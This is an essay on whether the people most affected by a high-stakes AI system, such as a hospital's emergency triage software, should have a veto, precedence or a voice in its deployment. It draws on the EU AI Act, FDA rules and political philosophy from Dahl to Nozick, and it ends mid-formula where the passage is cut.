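# Should the people most affected decide whether a high-stakes AI system is deployed?

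## The question and the terms it uses

Hospitals, welfare offices, employers, banks and police forces use AI systems to sort people, which can deprive them of health, liberty, income or life. Usually the organisation that builds or buys the system decides whether to deploy it. One question in AI governance is whether the people with the most to lose should be able to overrule that decision or make it themselves. This question draws heavily on two older subjects: democratic theory, which covers who is entitled to a say, and medical ethics, which covers who may authorise a risk to somebody's body.

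### Who decides now

UMass Memorial Health, a hospital system in Worcester, Massachusetts, began using software called KATE in February 2023. When a patient arrives in the emergency department, a triage nurse assigns a level on the Emergency Severity Index, which determines whom the doctors see first. KATE, made by Mednition, analyses what the nurse has entered, along with the patient's medical history, and alerts the nurse if a different level may fit better. It doesn't assign the level itself, but its alerts can change the order in which patients are seen. *Facing ED headwinds, UMass Memorial found relief in triage overhaul*, in *Becker's Hospital Review*, reports that the hospital was short of beds and experienced staff, and that many patients were leaving before anyone had seen them. UMass Memorial has since extended KATE to seven emergency departments. Other hospitals have tried similar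 tools. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*, published in 2026, describes a trial that randomly assigned 18,000 adult patients to an AI-supported system or one of two conventional scales.

The hospital's managers made the decision. Because the nurses have a union, the managers involved nursing leaders and union representatives early, and had to calm a fear that the alerts would be used to punish nurses for mistakes. Becker's Hospital Review names no patient or patients' group among the people consulted. Hospitals buy most of their equipment this way. Still, only the nurses, who could face discipline, had representatives, even though patients could die of an infection that nobody had spotted.

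The regulator has a narrower job than the company or the hospital. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical software that counts as a device. Congress exempted some software that only advises clinicians, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. To qualify, software must let a clinician independently review the basis of each recommendation, and the FDA thinks a clinician is unlikely to have time for that when the task is critical and urgent. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke therefore remains a device. The guidance gives no example of a tool that ranks emergency patients in general, but the same reasoning seems to apply to one. The exemption does not depend on whether patients want the software.

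The European Union's AI Act governs more of the hospital's own decision. *Annex III* lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" among the Act's high-risk uses. Under *Article 27*, a public hospital, or a private one that provides a public service, will have to write an assessment before first use that covers which groups the system is likely to affect, what harm it could do them, how humans will oversee it, and how people can complain. The hospital must then notify a regulator of the results, but it doesn't need anyone's agreement. *Recital 96*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds only that deployers "could involve" representatives of the affected groups.

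Even this duty will not apply to the listed uses until 2 December 2027, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the start date. It may also not cover every triage tool. Draft Commission guidelines state that a triage system may qualify as a medical device, according to *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. Article 27 applies only to systems on the Annex III list, so a triage tool that is high-risk solely because it is a medical device would not need the assessment.

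### The terms

Deployment means putting an AI system to use on or among people outside the team that built it. The developer builds the system and the deployer puts it to use. In the case of KATE, Mednition is the developer and UMass Memorial is the deployer. A company that releases its own chatbot is both developer and deployer.

A stake is how much a person stands to gain or lose from the decision, counting both the size of the effect and its probability. The AI Act's *Article 3* defines risk similarly, as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but leaves out gains. Gains belong in a stake because refusing a good system can hurt people, just as deploying a bad one can. For example, an internal review at UMass Memorial found that the triage tool KATE could have flagged sepsis patients an hour earlier than the usual routine.

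A system is high-stakes when it can cause some people to lose their health, liberty, income or life. *Annex III* of the EU's AI Act illustrates the range: hiring and dismissal, welfare benefits, credit, policing, asylum claims, the courts, and the supply of water and electricity. A system can still be high-stakes when a human makes the final decision. *Essential Services*, a set of worked examples from the European Commission, classifies software that flags benefit claims for investigation as high-risk even though a case handler then decides, because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. The Act covers the most capable general-purpose models separately, under "systemic risk", which includes harm to society as a whole.

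The people most affected are those with the largest stakes, but stakes can be measured per person or summed over a group. Per person, the people most affected by KATE are probably the few whose dangerous illness looks like a minor one. Summed over a group, the largest stake could belong to the many more patients who wait slightly longer or shorter because KATE changed someone else's place in the queue. These groups may well want different things.

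If the affected people have precedence, their judgement settles the matter unless a good enough reason of a stated kind overrides it. That judgement can count in favour of a system that a hospital would rather not buy. A veto is narrower than precedence because it can only block a deployment, but it is also stronger, since it stands whatever anyone thinks of the reasons behind it unless the rules provide for an override. Consultation leaves the hospital free to do as it had planned once it has listened to its patients.

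Consent is a competent person's informed and voluntary agreement to what is done to them. Permission is authorisation that a guardian or group gives on behalf of others. If UMass Memorial had an elected patients' council and the council approved KATE, the hospital would have permission. A patient who had voted against the council's majority would be subject to that decision without having consented to it.

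*Article 61* of the EU AI Act requires developers to get each person's informed consent when they test a high-risk AI system on people in real-world conditions, outside the supervised schemes that the Act calls sandboxes. People may refuse, or withdraw at any time without giving a reason or being penalised. The Act has no such general requirement for ordinary use of the same system. A patient could therefore refuse to take part in the test of a triage tool and later be triaged by the finished product in the same waiting room, with no say in the matter. The reason for this difference may be partly practical. A trial can leave one person out, but patients in a waiting room share a single queue, so a patient who opts out of the software still waits behind people whom the software has moved up.

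### Whether, on what terms, and how the system behaves

Arguments about public control of AI often run three questions together:

1. Should anyone deploy the system at all? For UMass Memorial this was the choice to use KATE or carry on without it.
2. On what terms? The hospital might confine KATE to certain departments, forbid managers to use its alerts in disciplinary cases, or promise to publish its errors.
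3. How should the system behave? KATE could raise an alert on slight evidence, which would catch more sepsis and interrupt nurses more often, or hold back until the evidence is strong.

A claim to decide about deployment is a claim to decide whether a system is deployed and on what terms. The boundaries between deployment, its terms and the system's behaviour are not sharp. A demand about behaviour becomes a term of deployment when someone makes it a condition, and harsh enough terms amount to a refusal. But giving people power over the system's behaviour after the decision to release it does not give them power over that decision.

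The best-known experiments in public participation have mostly been about how AI systems behave. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) points to two as promising first steps: Meta's Community Forums, which asked panels of ordinary people about the company's products, and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, in which members of the public helped write the principles for training a language model. Neither gave participants the power to stop a release.

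Bargaining over terms is easier to see in disputes over data centres, the buildings that house the computers on which AI runs. *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), describes communities that companies consult but that rarely feel heard. Its recommendations include Community Benefit Agreements, in which a company makes enforceable commitments on matters such as environmental protection and local jobs. IHRB concedes that these agreements depend heavily on a community's bargaining power. A town that could refuse the data centre would presumably get better terms, so the power to refuse matters even if residents expect to approve it.

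The word "democratise" has added to the confusion. AI companies were already using it freely when *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguished four of its meanings. Democratising use means making AI systems easier for many people to use, as Microsoft proposed to do by building AI into every application. Democratising development means letting more people build and modify the systems, for instance by publishing a model that anyone can download. Democratising profits means spreading the money, through taxes or a company's binding promise to give away part of an enormous windfall. Democratising governance means spreading influence over decisions about whether, how and by whom AI should be used, developed and shared.

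These aims can conflict. Seger and colleagues give the example of drug-discovery software, which would mainly benefit pharmaceutical researchers but which other people could use to find new poisons. A public that understood this might vote to restrict access, which would make governance of the software more democratic but its use less so. Seger and colleagues give priority to governance in such cases, because they think wide access is worth having only if the people it affects want it.

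Only the governance sense bears on who should decide about deployment, and even there the paper is inconsistent about whose views should count. It says decisions should reflect the will of "the people being impacted", but it also refers to "societal preferences", and the method it claims has the most democratic legitimacy is a panel chosen by lot to represent the population of a whole region or the world. In the case of KATE, these are different groups. Most Massachusetts residents are not in a UMass Memorial waiting room, although many could end up in one, and a representative panel of residents might include nobody who has ever had sepsis.

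### Four answers

On whether to deploy and on what terms, there are four main positions.

1. The developer or deployer decides, within the law. UMass Memorial may adopt any triage tool that the regulators allow, and a patient who dislikes it can complain, sue or try another hospital. This is roughly how things stand in both the United States and the European Union.
2. Elected government decides. A legislature, or an agency that answers to one, approves or forbids triage software on behalf of all citizens, whether or not they are ever likely to be patients. Seger and colleagues mention legislation, technical standards and a new AI agency on the model of the FDA as ways to do it.
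3. The affected have precedence. The hospital follows the judgement of its patients, or of whoever properly speaks for them, unless it can show a reason of a kind that the rules named beforehand. Danger to people outside the group might be such a reason, and the hospital's own convenience presumably would not.
4. The affected have a veto. The hospital may propose a triage tool and the patients may block it. They cannot make the hospital buy one, and the hospital gains nothing by having the better argument unless it persuades them.

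Different ways of deciding can be combined. For example, a government could give patients a veto by law, and a veto could cover a system's first deployment but not later updates.

The case for precedence or a veto gets much of its intuitive appeal from a comparison with guardianship. A guardian has legal authority to decide for a dependant, who is a child or an adult unable to decide. Outside an emergency, a surgeon needs permission to operate on a child from someone with authority to decide for the child, even if the surgeon is right that the operation is wise, knows far more than the parents, and wants only the child's recovery. If a developer or a hospital is in the surgeon's position, expertise and good intentions alone don't entitle it to expose people to a dangerous system. It is harder to say who is in the parents' position, because most of the people in a waiting room are competent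 adults, and they may disagree with one another.

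## Whether being affected gives a claim to decide

Someone who complains that UMass Memorial adopted the triage software KATE without asking its patients might mean either that the hospital made a worse decision than it would have with their help, or that it wronged them, however good the decision was. Listening to patients would probably answer the first complaint. If the hospital wronged them, they may have a claim to something stronger than being heard.

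### What affected people know

The argument from quality runs:

1. The people a system affects know things about their own situation that its developer and deployer do not.
2. Whoever decides on deployment will decide better with that knowledge.
3. Giving affected people influence is a good way to get it.
4. So affected people should have influence over deployment.

In *The Right to AI*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) draw on Jane Jacobs, who in 1961 attacked American planners for rebuilding neighbourhoods without regard to what the residents knew about them. They think that communities living with AI systems have the same sort of knowledge. One can imagine an emergency department patient who speaks little English and knows that nurses often misrecord her symptoms. Those errors would distort KATE's output, and the managers who bought the software may not know about them.

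The premises are plausible, but what patients know supports only giving them a voice in the decision. If the hospital could learn the same things from interviews or a trial, this argument gives it no further reason to share the decision. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, raise this objection to any case for public control that rests only on outcomes, since such a case fails if another method produces better ones. A veto might be useful because managers would presumably listen more carefully to people who could stop them, but that wouldn't show that patients have a right to one.

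*The urban right to AI* (2026), on AI systems in public spaces, proposes that residents decide which risks are acceptable and that experts work within those limits. Judging which risks are acceptable is only partly a matter of knowledge. A patient who would rather wait an extra hour than have software read her psychiatric history is making a choice about her own life, not telling the hospital a fact it missed. The hospital can fairly ask why that choice should be hers.

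### The all-affected principle

One answer is that it affects her. The all-affected principle turns this into a general rule:

1. Everyone whom a decision affects should be able to influence it.
2. A decision to deploy a high-stakes AI system affects the people whom the system could cost their health, liberty, income or life.
3. So those people should be able to influence the decision.

Nearly all the disagreement is about the rule in the first premise. *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray's introduction to a 2024 volume of essays, traces the rule to a maxim of Roman law: "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". The maxim required approval, while its modern versions require only influence. Robert Dahl, an American political scientist, revived the idea in 1970 as a right to participate in any government whose decisions affect you. He thought it was very likely the best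 general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also listed its awkward results, such as Latin Americans being able to claim a vote in US elections.

According to *The All Affected Interests Principle* (Warren, 2017), the intuition behind the principle is that people want a say in what significantly affects their lives because without one they are at the mercy of forces they can barely control. Fung and Gray illustrate this with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas cools the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere. Some countries get milder weather and others get worse storms, but the people who live there have no democratic means of influencing him. The people harmed seem to deserve some say, although they are neither his fellow citizens nor his customers.

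Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, took the principle furthest. As Fung and Gray describe his position, everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that could possibly affect them. In his chapter for their volume, he argues that it made sense for people who lived near one another to govern themselves together when most of their dealings were local, but that political authority should follow those dealings now that they cross borders. Whether anyone could draw up the list of voters is a separate difficulty, known as the boundary problem.

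People who accept the principle still have to say how much influence it demands. Fung and Gray count voting, speaking at a council meeting and belonging to a union as influence, but they also count a mere legal duty on decision-makers to review how their decisions affect people. By that standard, the assessment that the EU's AI Act will require of public hospitals would weakly satisfy the principle. Gould (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle and Labor Rights*, asks for more. She thinks people have a right to "democratic input" when a decision could seriously impair their ability to realise their basic human rights, and that decision-makers can't meet this requirement merely by imagining what those people would say. She also thinks that when outsiders stand to be more affected than the decision-makers, some of those outsiders should have full rights of participation or representation. Patients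 are in roughly that position relative to hospital managers.

Even full participation does not include a veto. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, argue that the weight of a person's vote should depend only on how much the decision affects that person's interests. A patient with a large stake would then have a heavily weighted vote, but enough votes with less weight could still outweigh it. Refusing to deploy a system also affects people. If some patients could veto KATE, the patients whose sepsis it would have caught would have no way to get it. The principle therefore supports giving affected people a say, but counts against letting any one group make the final decision. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* points out that the principle also takes influence away from people whom a decision doesn't affect, because they have no claim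 to take part.

Other critics would concede only that decision-makers owe affected outsiders consideration, a view Hayward (2024) reports in *Cities, Structural Power, and the All-Affected Principle*. On this view, a hospital could do its duty to patients by thinking carefully about them.

### Nozick's suitors

The philosopher Robert Nozick, in his defence of a minimal state, *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), argued that being deeply affected by a decision does not give people even a right to a voice in it. In his example, four men propose to a woman. Her choice will deeply affect all four, along with anyone else who hoped to marry one of them. Yet the men have no right to a share in the decision, and nobody would suggest that they and the woman vote on whom she marries.

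Nozick gives two other cases. Most of the musicians in the conductor Arturo Toscanini's orchestra would have found worse jobs if he had retired, but they had no right to a say in his retirement. If you lend a group of people your bus for a year and they arrange their lives around it, they can't vote to keep it when you come home. Nozick allows that the woman, Toscanini and the bus owner perhaps ought to think about the effect on others, but he denies that the others have a right to take part in the decision.

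How much a person stands to lose makes no difference. *Rights Theory* (2016), a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, retells the story with a rejected man who finds life not worth living and dies miserable and alone. He had no claim on the woman's decision, even though his loss could hardly be larger. If that is right, being the person most affected can't by itself give anyone a veto or even a vote.

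For Nozick, a claim to decide depends on which rights people have. These are mostly rights against interference, such as rights not to be killed, assaulted or robbed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* quotes him as still holding in 2001 that respect for these negative rights is all that a society may enforce. On this view, a company that has built a model with its own money is like the bus owner, and may keep the model to itself or withdraw a chatbot that people have come to depend on.

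Companies also have a defence that doesn't depend on ownership. In an essay for Publix, Annette Zimmermann describes and rejects a common belief that only the big technology firms have the knowledge, money and speed to stay ahead of undemocratic rivals, and that they should therefore decide alone. Like the argument from patients' knowledge, this defence is based on results, so it fails if another arrangement would do as well.

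The ownership argument is stronger, at least against compelling a release. Few people think patients could force Mednition to sell KATE to their hospital, and a veto wouldn't give them that power.

### When the decision does harm

In a variation of the story, the woman accepts one of the men, and the couple decide to celebrate by firing a cannon over the houses of the other three. This decision also affects the rejected suitors, but her right to choose a husband is irrelevant to it. Each of them can object to the cannon on his own, without waiting for a vote.

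Nozick would agree. He says that some ways of affecting people's lives, such as killing them or cutting off an arm, are wrong because they violate their rights. He also imagines a manufacturer who wants to use an efficient but very dangerous process, and says that neighbours who stop him would "surely not" have to compensate him for the money he loses. Owning the factory never gave him a right to endanger the people around it, and a developer presumably has no greater right to do so because they own the software.

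The suitors example applies to some AI systems but not others. A private employer whose software rejects an applicant withholds a job she had no right to, so her position is close to the suitors', provided the software doesn't discriminate unlawfully. A welfare agency whose software stops a payment guaranteed by law takes something from the claimant, and a police force that detains the wrong man by relying on software takes much more. Triage is harder to classify. The hospital didn't cause the infection, so a delay could be seen as withholding a benefit. But a patient in an emergency department has a claim to treatment in order of need, while a suitor has no claim to marriage, so moving her down the queue by mistake looks much more like a harm.

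One can accept this without giving the people affected a say. Ben Saunders, in *Defining the demos*, proposes limiting what a group may do instead of including more people in it. We normally forbid a man to injure his neighbours rather than let them vote on how he lives. Similarly, a group could run its own affairs as long as it did not harm outsiders. For AI, this would mean strict laws against harming people, with deployers free to decide everything else.

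Forbidding harm works well for a cannon aimed at a house, but less well for a triage tool, which will eventually harm somebody and may help many more. A ban on every risk of harm would rule out the tool and also the nurses' unaided judgement, which is sometimes wrong too, so somebody has to decide how much risk is too much.

### Risk without consent

A person exposed to danger might say that the decision is hers, because the danger is to her. The argument can be put like this:

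1. People have a right that others not seriously harm them without their consent.
2. Exposing people to a serious risk of such harm also infringes a right of theirs, even if the harm never comes.
3. Deploying a high-stakes AI system exposes some people to a serious risk of such harm.
4. Only the person who has a right can waive it.
5. So deploying the system without those people's consent infringes their rights.

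This leads directly to a veto for each exposed person. How firm the veto is depends on how firm the right is. *The Realm of Rights* (Thomson 1990) considers the right not to have your nose broken. If you have that right against me, other things being equal I ought not to break your nose, and you may defend yourself if I try. "Other things being equal" leaves room for exceptions. If a right against risk worked the same way, patients would have something closer to precedence, because the hospital could go ahead without their consent, but only for a weighty reason.

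The second premise needs defending, because it is odd to say that a risk wrongs someone it never harms. In *Imposing Risk* (2017), John Oberdiek compares risk to traps laid on ground that someone must cross. Even a walker who misses every trap has lost safe paths he could have taken, and with them some control over his life.

The trouble is knowing where to stop, since trains and mines endanger passers-by too. Nozick, whose own theory rests on rights, admitted that risk poses serious problems for it. He considered a fixed line, on which an act violates someone's rights if

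*probability of harm × size of harm ≥ v*

for some set value *v*. But his tradition holds that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so *v* could hardly be larger than a penny's worth of harm. Suppose, for illustration, that a death counts as a loss of $10 million. Then any act with more than a one-in-a-billion chance of killing a particular person would violate that person's rights. Nozick could find no principled place to put the line.

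Sune Holm, in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016), examines two ways to solve this problem. A theorist can set a threshold below which risks don't count, or can allow people to infringe rights as long as they owe compensation for doing so. Holm finds serious practical problems with both, and concludes that the right seems indefensible unless someone can say where the threshold lies. Compensation has a further defect when the harm is death, because the person harmed can't receive it.

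In *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), Sven Ove Hansson argues that people have a right not to be exposed to risk, but he thinks that requiring everyone's consent would block every project. He therefore allows the right to be overridden when the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving might pass this test, since drivers endanger one another and all of them get to travel. Patients don't endanger Mednition or the hospital's managers in return, but KATE could still pass by lowering each patient's own chance of dying unnoticed in the waiting room. Fraud-detection software used on benefit claimants would be less likely to pass, because the savings go mainly to the treasury, while honest claimants gain little and risk being falsely accused.

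The veto that this argument supports also differs from the one that a patients' council would have. If each patient holds the right, a council can't waive it for a patient who voted no, and that patient couldn't opt out because everyone shares one queue. Under a strict reading of the argument, any single patient could stop the software. The argument is most convincing when a deployer exposes a few identifiable people to a large risk and could ask each of them.

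Usually it couldn't, because nobody can say in advance which patient KATE will misjudge. Nozick discusses acts like this, where someone will suffer but no one can find out beforehand who, and he is inclined to permit some of them if the victims get compensation afterwards. He excludes acts that spread fear, and he doesn't think marginal benefits are enough. But he concedes that requiring "great enough" benefits is little help without "some social mechanism" for deciding which benefits qualify.

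That concession weakens his case against a right to a say. In discussing the suitors, he sets aside decisions that other people have a right to make and acts that violate rights, and doubts that anything important remains to have a say in. His chapter on risk suggests that a great deal does. High-stakes AI systems mostly cause harm by chance, to people no one can identify beforehand, and somebody has to judge whether the benefits justify it. The story of the suitors gives no reason to leave that judgement to the developer, which would be judging its own case.

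### Domination

The argument from risk has little to offer the job applicant, who has no right to the job. The argument from domination does better:

1. Others dominate people when they can set the conditions of those people's lives and the people have no matching power over them.
2. Developers and deployers of many AI systems have this one-sided power.
3. Domination is unjust even when the results are good.
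4. So the people living under these systems should share control over them.

Wielinga and Buijsman take the first premise from Iris Marion Young, a political philosopher who held that justice concerns power and standing as well as who gets what. Their examples include recruitment software, credit scoring, border control, and the algorithms behind search engines and social media feeds. A rejected suitor can court somebody else, but if most employers in a trade bought the same screening software, one company's design choices could shut a job applicant out of the trade, and she would have no power over that company.

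Wielinga and Buijsman also argue from how people react to procedures. Studies of courts and other authorities find that people care whether someone listened to them and took their needs seriously, even when they lose. They cite a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. Participants didn't think the division fairer when the rules were explained to them, but they did when they could discuss and change it, even though 80% of the groups changed nothing. The participants may have valued being heard, or, as Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge, they may have discovered that no better division existed. Either way, a hospital could make patients feel respected through good communication without respecting them, so the case for letting them decide must rest mainly on Young's argument.

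They conclude from it that affected groups, especially oppressed ones, should have representatives whose views decision-makers consider on their merits and give due weight. Young's definition of domination seems to require more, because a hospital that gave its patients' views due weight and then did what it thought best would still be setting the conditions alone.

A veto would end that imbalance, but it could create another. If patients with one illness could block a tool that patients with a different illness needed, they would have power over those patients' lives without being accountable to anyone. The argument from domination can support a veto where the people who hold it would also bear most of the harm from refusing, but otherwise it favours shared control.

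### Himmelreich's objections

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that the call has weak grounds and that wider participation would duplicate existing institutions, use up scarce resources, create new moral oversights, and be the wrong response to the injustices that prompted the call.

One objection to participation is that the grounds for it are weak. Participation takes time and money and may produce worse decisions, so it needs a justification. *Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) sets out a critic's reasoning before replying to it. Coercion, a pervasive effect on people's lives, or their involvement in a cooperative system could justify participation, but the critic thinks AI adds none of these. For example, a welfare agency could stop people's payments before it bought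 any software, so the coercion comes from the agency.

Maas and Moreno Inglés grant that a single application may create no new coercion. But they argue that, across society as a whole, medicine, finance and the courts now use so much AI that people can no longer opt out of it, and that being forced to live under these systems is also a kind of coercion. This stretches the meaning of the word. Nobody can easily opt out of the electricity grid either, and most people take that as a reason to regulate the grid, not to give each town a veto over its design. The lack of an exit is a better answer to the claim that a patient who dislikes one hospital's software can always go to another hospital.

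A weakness in Himmelreich's argument is that if the coercive power belongs to the welfare agency, claimants may have a claim to a say over what the agency does, including which software it buys. His point would show that AI isn't a special case, but claimants could accept that without weakening their claim. Wielinga and Buijsman add that his argument doesn't fit every case, since search engines and social networks get their influence from their algorithms and had no power before them.

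His objection about resources is harder to dismiss. The people with the most reason to take part often have the least time and money, so participation can give more influence to people who are better off. Wielinga and Buijsman would pay participants, but they admit that many people on unemployment benefits can't work and so may be unable to participate even if paid. They also suggest involving people more in governing systems than in designing them, because governance gives people control and requires less of them. By that reasoning, a veto might be one of the less demanding forms of participation, since refusing a system takes less effort than helping to build it. *The urban right to AI* replies that the effort should grow with the risk, and that a harmful deployment costs money too. It concedes that organised interests can capture participatory bodies.

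Himmelreich objects that a democratic process won't necessarily fix injustices such as discriminatory hiring software, because voters can be prejudiced. Wielinga and Buijsman answer that a process that effectively represents oppressed groups is likely to help, though they accept that majority voting alone would not. Himmelreich's objection is therefore much stronger against a general poll than against giving power to the people whom the software would treat unjustly.

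In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reject eight sceptical arguments as misconceptions, though they accept that democratising AI may have real drawbacks. Maas and Moreno Inglés agree with Himmelreich that much of the debate about participation is superficial, but they propose the opposite remedy. They think real control would require, among other things, the power to refuse a system's development altogether, an option that participatory projects often leave out.

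### Whether legislatures already speak for the affected

If participation duplicates existing institutions, as Himmelreich says, then European patients have already had their say by electing the politicians who passed the AI Act. Wielinga and Buijsman reply that any such law leaves important choices open. Suppose a legislature required AI systems that generate text to watermark their output. The legislature would still not have decided whether companies may replace their translators with watermarked AI. Wielinga and Buijsman also cite a study of Dutch municipalities which found that civil servants often introduce algorithms without any policy decision by politicians.

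The reply shows that no elected official has made these choices. But the legislature could make them by passing a more detailed law, so it doesn't follow that the people affected should. Himmelreich proposes making the administrative and executive side of government more democratic. A welfare agency that was properly accountable to the public might never buy the software that claimants fear. Wielinga and Buijsman accept that when a democratically legitimate law expressly allows or forbids something, no further democratic decision is needed, at least in principle, unless the lawmakers paid too little attention to the affected groups.

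That exception could be large. A claimant whose payments are at stake has one vote, the same as a taxpayer who will never claim anything, and claimants are usually a minority. Asylum seekers, who are among the people with the most to lose, can't vote for the government that will decide, perhaps with the help of software, whether they can stay.

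## Working out who is affected and how much

Before asylum seekers or benefit claimants can have a say over the software used to assess their cases, somebody has to decide who is entitled to take part. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Voting can't solve it because, as Eerik Lagerspetz points out in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, a vote on who belongs to the group would need its own list of voters, which would need another vote, and so on without end.

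Whether a decision affects someone often depends on what is decided. This makes the all-affected principle hard to use for choosing who decides, even though being affected looks like a fact that one could check without a vote.

### Actually affected, possibly affected, subjected

Suppose a town must either accept a project, which would change only A's situation, or do nothing, which would change only B's. If only those actually affected by the decision have the right to take part, A should be the sole voter when the project goes ahead and B when it doesn't, but nobody can tell which until the vote is over. Lagerspetz takes this problem from Goodin and thinks it plausible that both A and B should take part whatever the outcome.

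The obvious repair is to include everyone the decision could possibly affect. That would be almost everyone, because a town could always spend its money or its officials' time on something else that might have benefited them. Goodin concludes that ideally everyone in the world would have a vote, but he admits that this is impractical and suggests looking for the closest workable arrangement. Lagerspetz replies that the principle was supposed to help us draw boundaries. If the ideal has no boundaries, we can't use it to judge whether a national vote or a local one is the better substitute.

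The problem is smaller for AI deployment, because a proposal names a particular system and place, and the alternative is usually to carry on as before. The affected people are those whose prospects differ between these two options, and one can estimate who they are before anyone votes. Fung and Gray describe the option of counting only effects on important interests, such as health or liberty, which would shorten the list further.

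But fixing the options gives power to whoever fixes them. If UMass Memorial's managers ask only whether to use the triage software KATE or keep the present routine, patients who would have gained from two extra nurses no longer count as affected. Miller, in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, argues that one has to consider together where and to whom decisions apply, who takes part, and which issues are on the agenda. Patients with a say over triage software would therefore need some say over the alternatives too, or the managers could control who gets a vote through the options they offer.

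Under a rival test, everyone subject to the decision's authority gets a say. Olympe de Gouges used this idea during the French Revolution to argue that if women could be sent to the scaffold, they should be able to enter the legislature. William Chan (2026), a political theorist at Cambridge, gives a modern example in *The boundary problem of democratising AI in the workplace*. If a government made citizens record their health in an AI app every week and prosecuted those who didn't, the citizens would be subject to its decision. People who choose to use a company's AI tool are affected by the company's decisions but not subject to them.

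This test works fairly well for welfare agencies and police forces but badly for hospitals. A hospital can keep a patient waiting but can't punish her for leaving, so the test might exclude someone who could die from the delay. The test also includes people with almost nothing at stake. Lagerspetz observes that many Finnish laws bind him even though, as an academic with little property, he could neither obey nor break them.

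In *Who Should Decide?*, Valentini (2024) rejects both tests as general rules. Hiring decisions greatly affect the candidates, but it would be absurd to put them on the hiring committee. Pupils are subject to their teacher's authority but don't get a vote on the exam. She concludes that who should decide depends on the purpose of the activity, on other moral principles such as keeping agreements, and on what is feasible.

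She illustrates this with two votes in 2016. As an Italian living in Britain, she thought the American presidential election would affect her at least as much as the Brexit referendum, but she felt more wronged by being excluded from the referendum. Britain could easily have let long-term EU residents vote, and those residents had moved there expecting to keep their rights as EU citizens. If she is right, people who already depend on a service may have an extra complaint when its managers change the terms without asking them.

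Her examples, like Nozick's example of the suitors, show that a large stake doesn't settle who should decide. Stakes still matter to the arguments about risk, because those arguments depend on how much danger a deployment imposes and on whom.

### Whether companies may leave outsiders out

Chan argues that companies have good reason to give outsiders less power than their own staff. He distinguishes three proposals for widening participation in AI: bringing outsiders into research and design, putting them on a company's internal AI oversight bodies, and giving the democratic state more control over the company. His argument for excluding outsiders concerns the first two.

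Chan considers four possible grounds for including people: the decisions affect them, they share an identity and values with the group, they are subject to its authority, or including them has good effects. He thinks outsiders meet only the first. Employees share a culture, and must follow orders or risk being sidelined or losing their jobs. Including outsiders might improve decisions or teach the public about AI, but he doesn't think either benefit requires giving them an equal say. Companies already invite outsiders to test their products, and people can learn about AI in other ways.

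He also argues that advocates of participation face a dilemma. The demand that outsiders have some say is trivial because hardly anyone disagrees with it, but if advocates want outsiders to have an equal say, they must explain why people who don't belong to the company should count as full members of it.

This is a reasonable case against giving patients equal votes in Mednition's design meetings, but a much weaker one against giving them a veto over deployment. Patients could have the power to refuse a triage tool without having any role in designing it, and that power would be significant. Chan considers only whether they should have some say or an equal say, which leaves out this option.

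Counting the grounds for each claim is also a poor way to compare claims. Being subject to their managers may entitle employees to a say over their working conditions, but it doesn't obviously entitle them to decide how much risk a patient should run. Shared values could make them worse judges of that risk. Chan prefers workplace democracy, in which employees share power with management, partly because staff who raise ethical concerns are in a weak position. He concedes that employees might unite behind profit instead, and relies on the democratic state to restrain them. That gives outsiders a say as citizens, which helps a patient who can vote more than an asylum seeker who can't.

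Other writers on workplace democracy draw the boundary differently. Stehr (2022), in *The Boundary Problem in Workplace Democracy*, argues that the all-affected principle is still the best test for a democratic company, even though it covers so many people. González-Ricoy and Magaña, in *The Demos of the Democratic Firm*, think that who should be included depends on why companies should be democratic, and they judge proposals on curbing objectionable corporate power and preserving efficiency. If the reason is to curb power, it would be odd to include only employees when a company has more power over some outsiders than over its own engineers.

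### How to size a stake

Official methods for assessing AI risk already include most of the criteria needed to work out who is affected and how much. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA*, a non-binding method for assessing AI's effects on human rights, assesses harm by its scale, scope, probability and reversibility. The EU AI Act's *Article 7*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, sets criteria for adding to the list of high-risk uses. These include whether people can reasonably opt out of the outcome and whether they are vulnerable relative to the deployer. Officials use these criteria to judge a whole system, but finding the people most affected requires applying them to each person, or at least to each group.

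Working out someone's stake starts with comparing what would probably happen to her with the system and without it. The relevant probability is how much deployment changes her chance of a given outcome. If a patient already had a 3% chance of dying and the software would raise it to 5%, her stake comes from the extra 2 percentage points.

Severity is how bad or good the outcome would be for the person affected, which depends on her circumstances. Losing a month's benefits is an inconvenience for a claimant with savings but could mean eviction for one without. Reversibility is how much of the loss a later correction could undo. An agency that stopped payments by mistake can repay the money, but that won't get an evicted claimant her flat back.

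People's ability to avoid the system limits their stakes. If a job applicant can easily apply to equally good employers that don't use a certain screening tool, she has little to fear from it, however inaccurate it is. As a rough formula,

*stake = the smaller of p × s and c*

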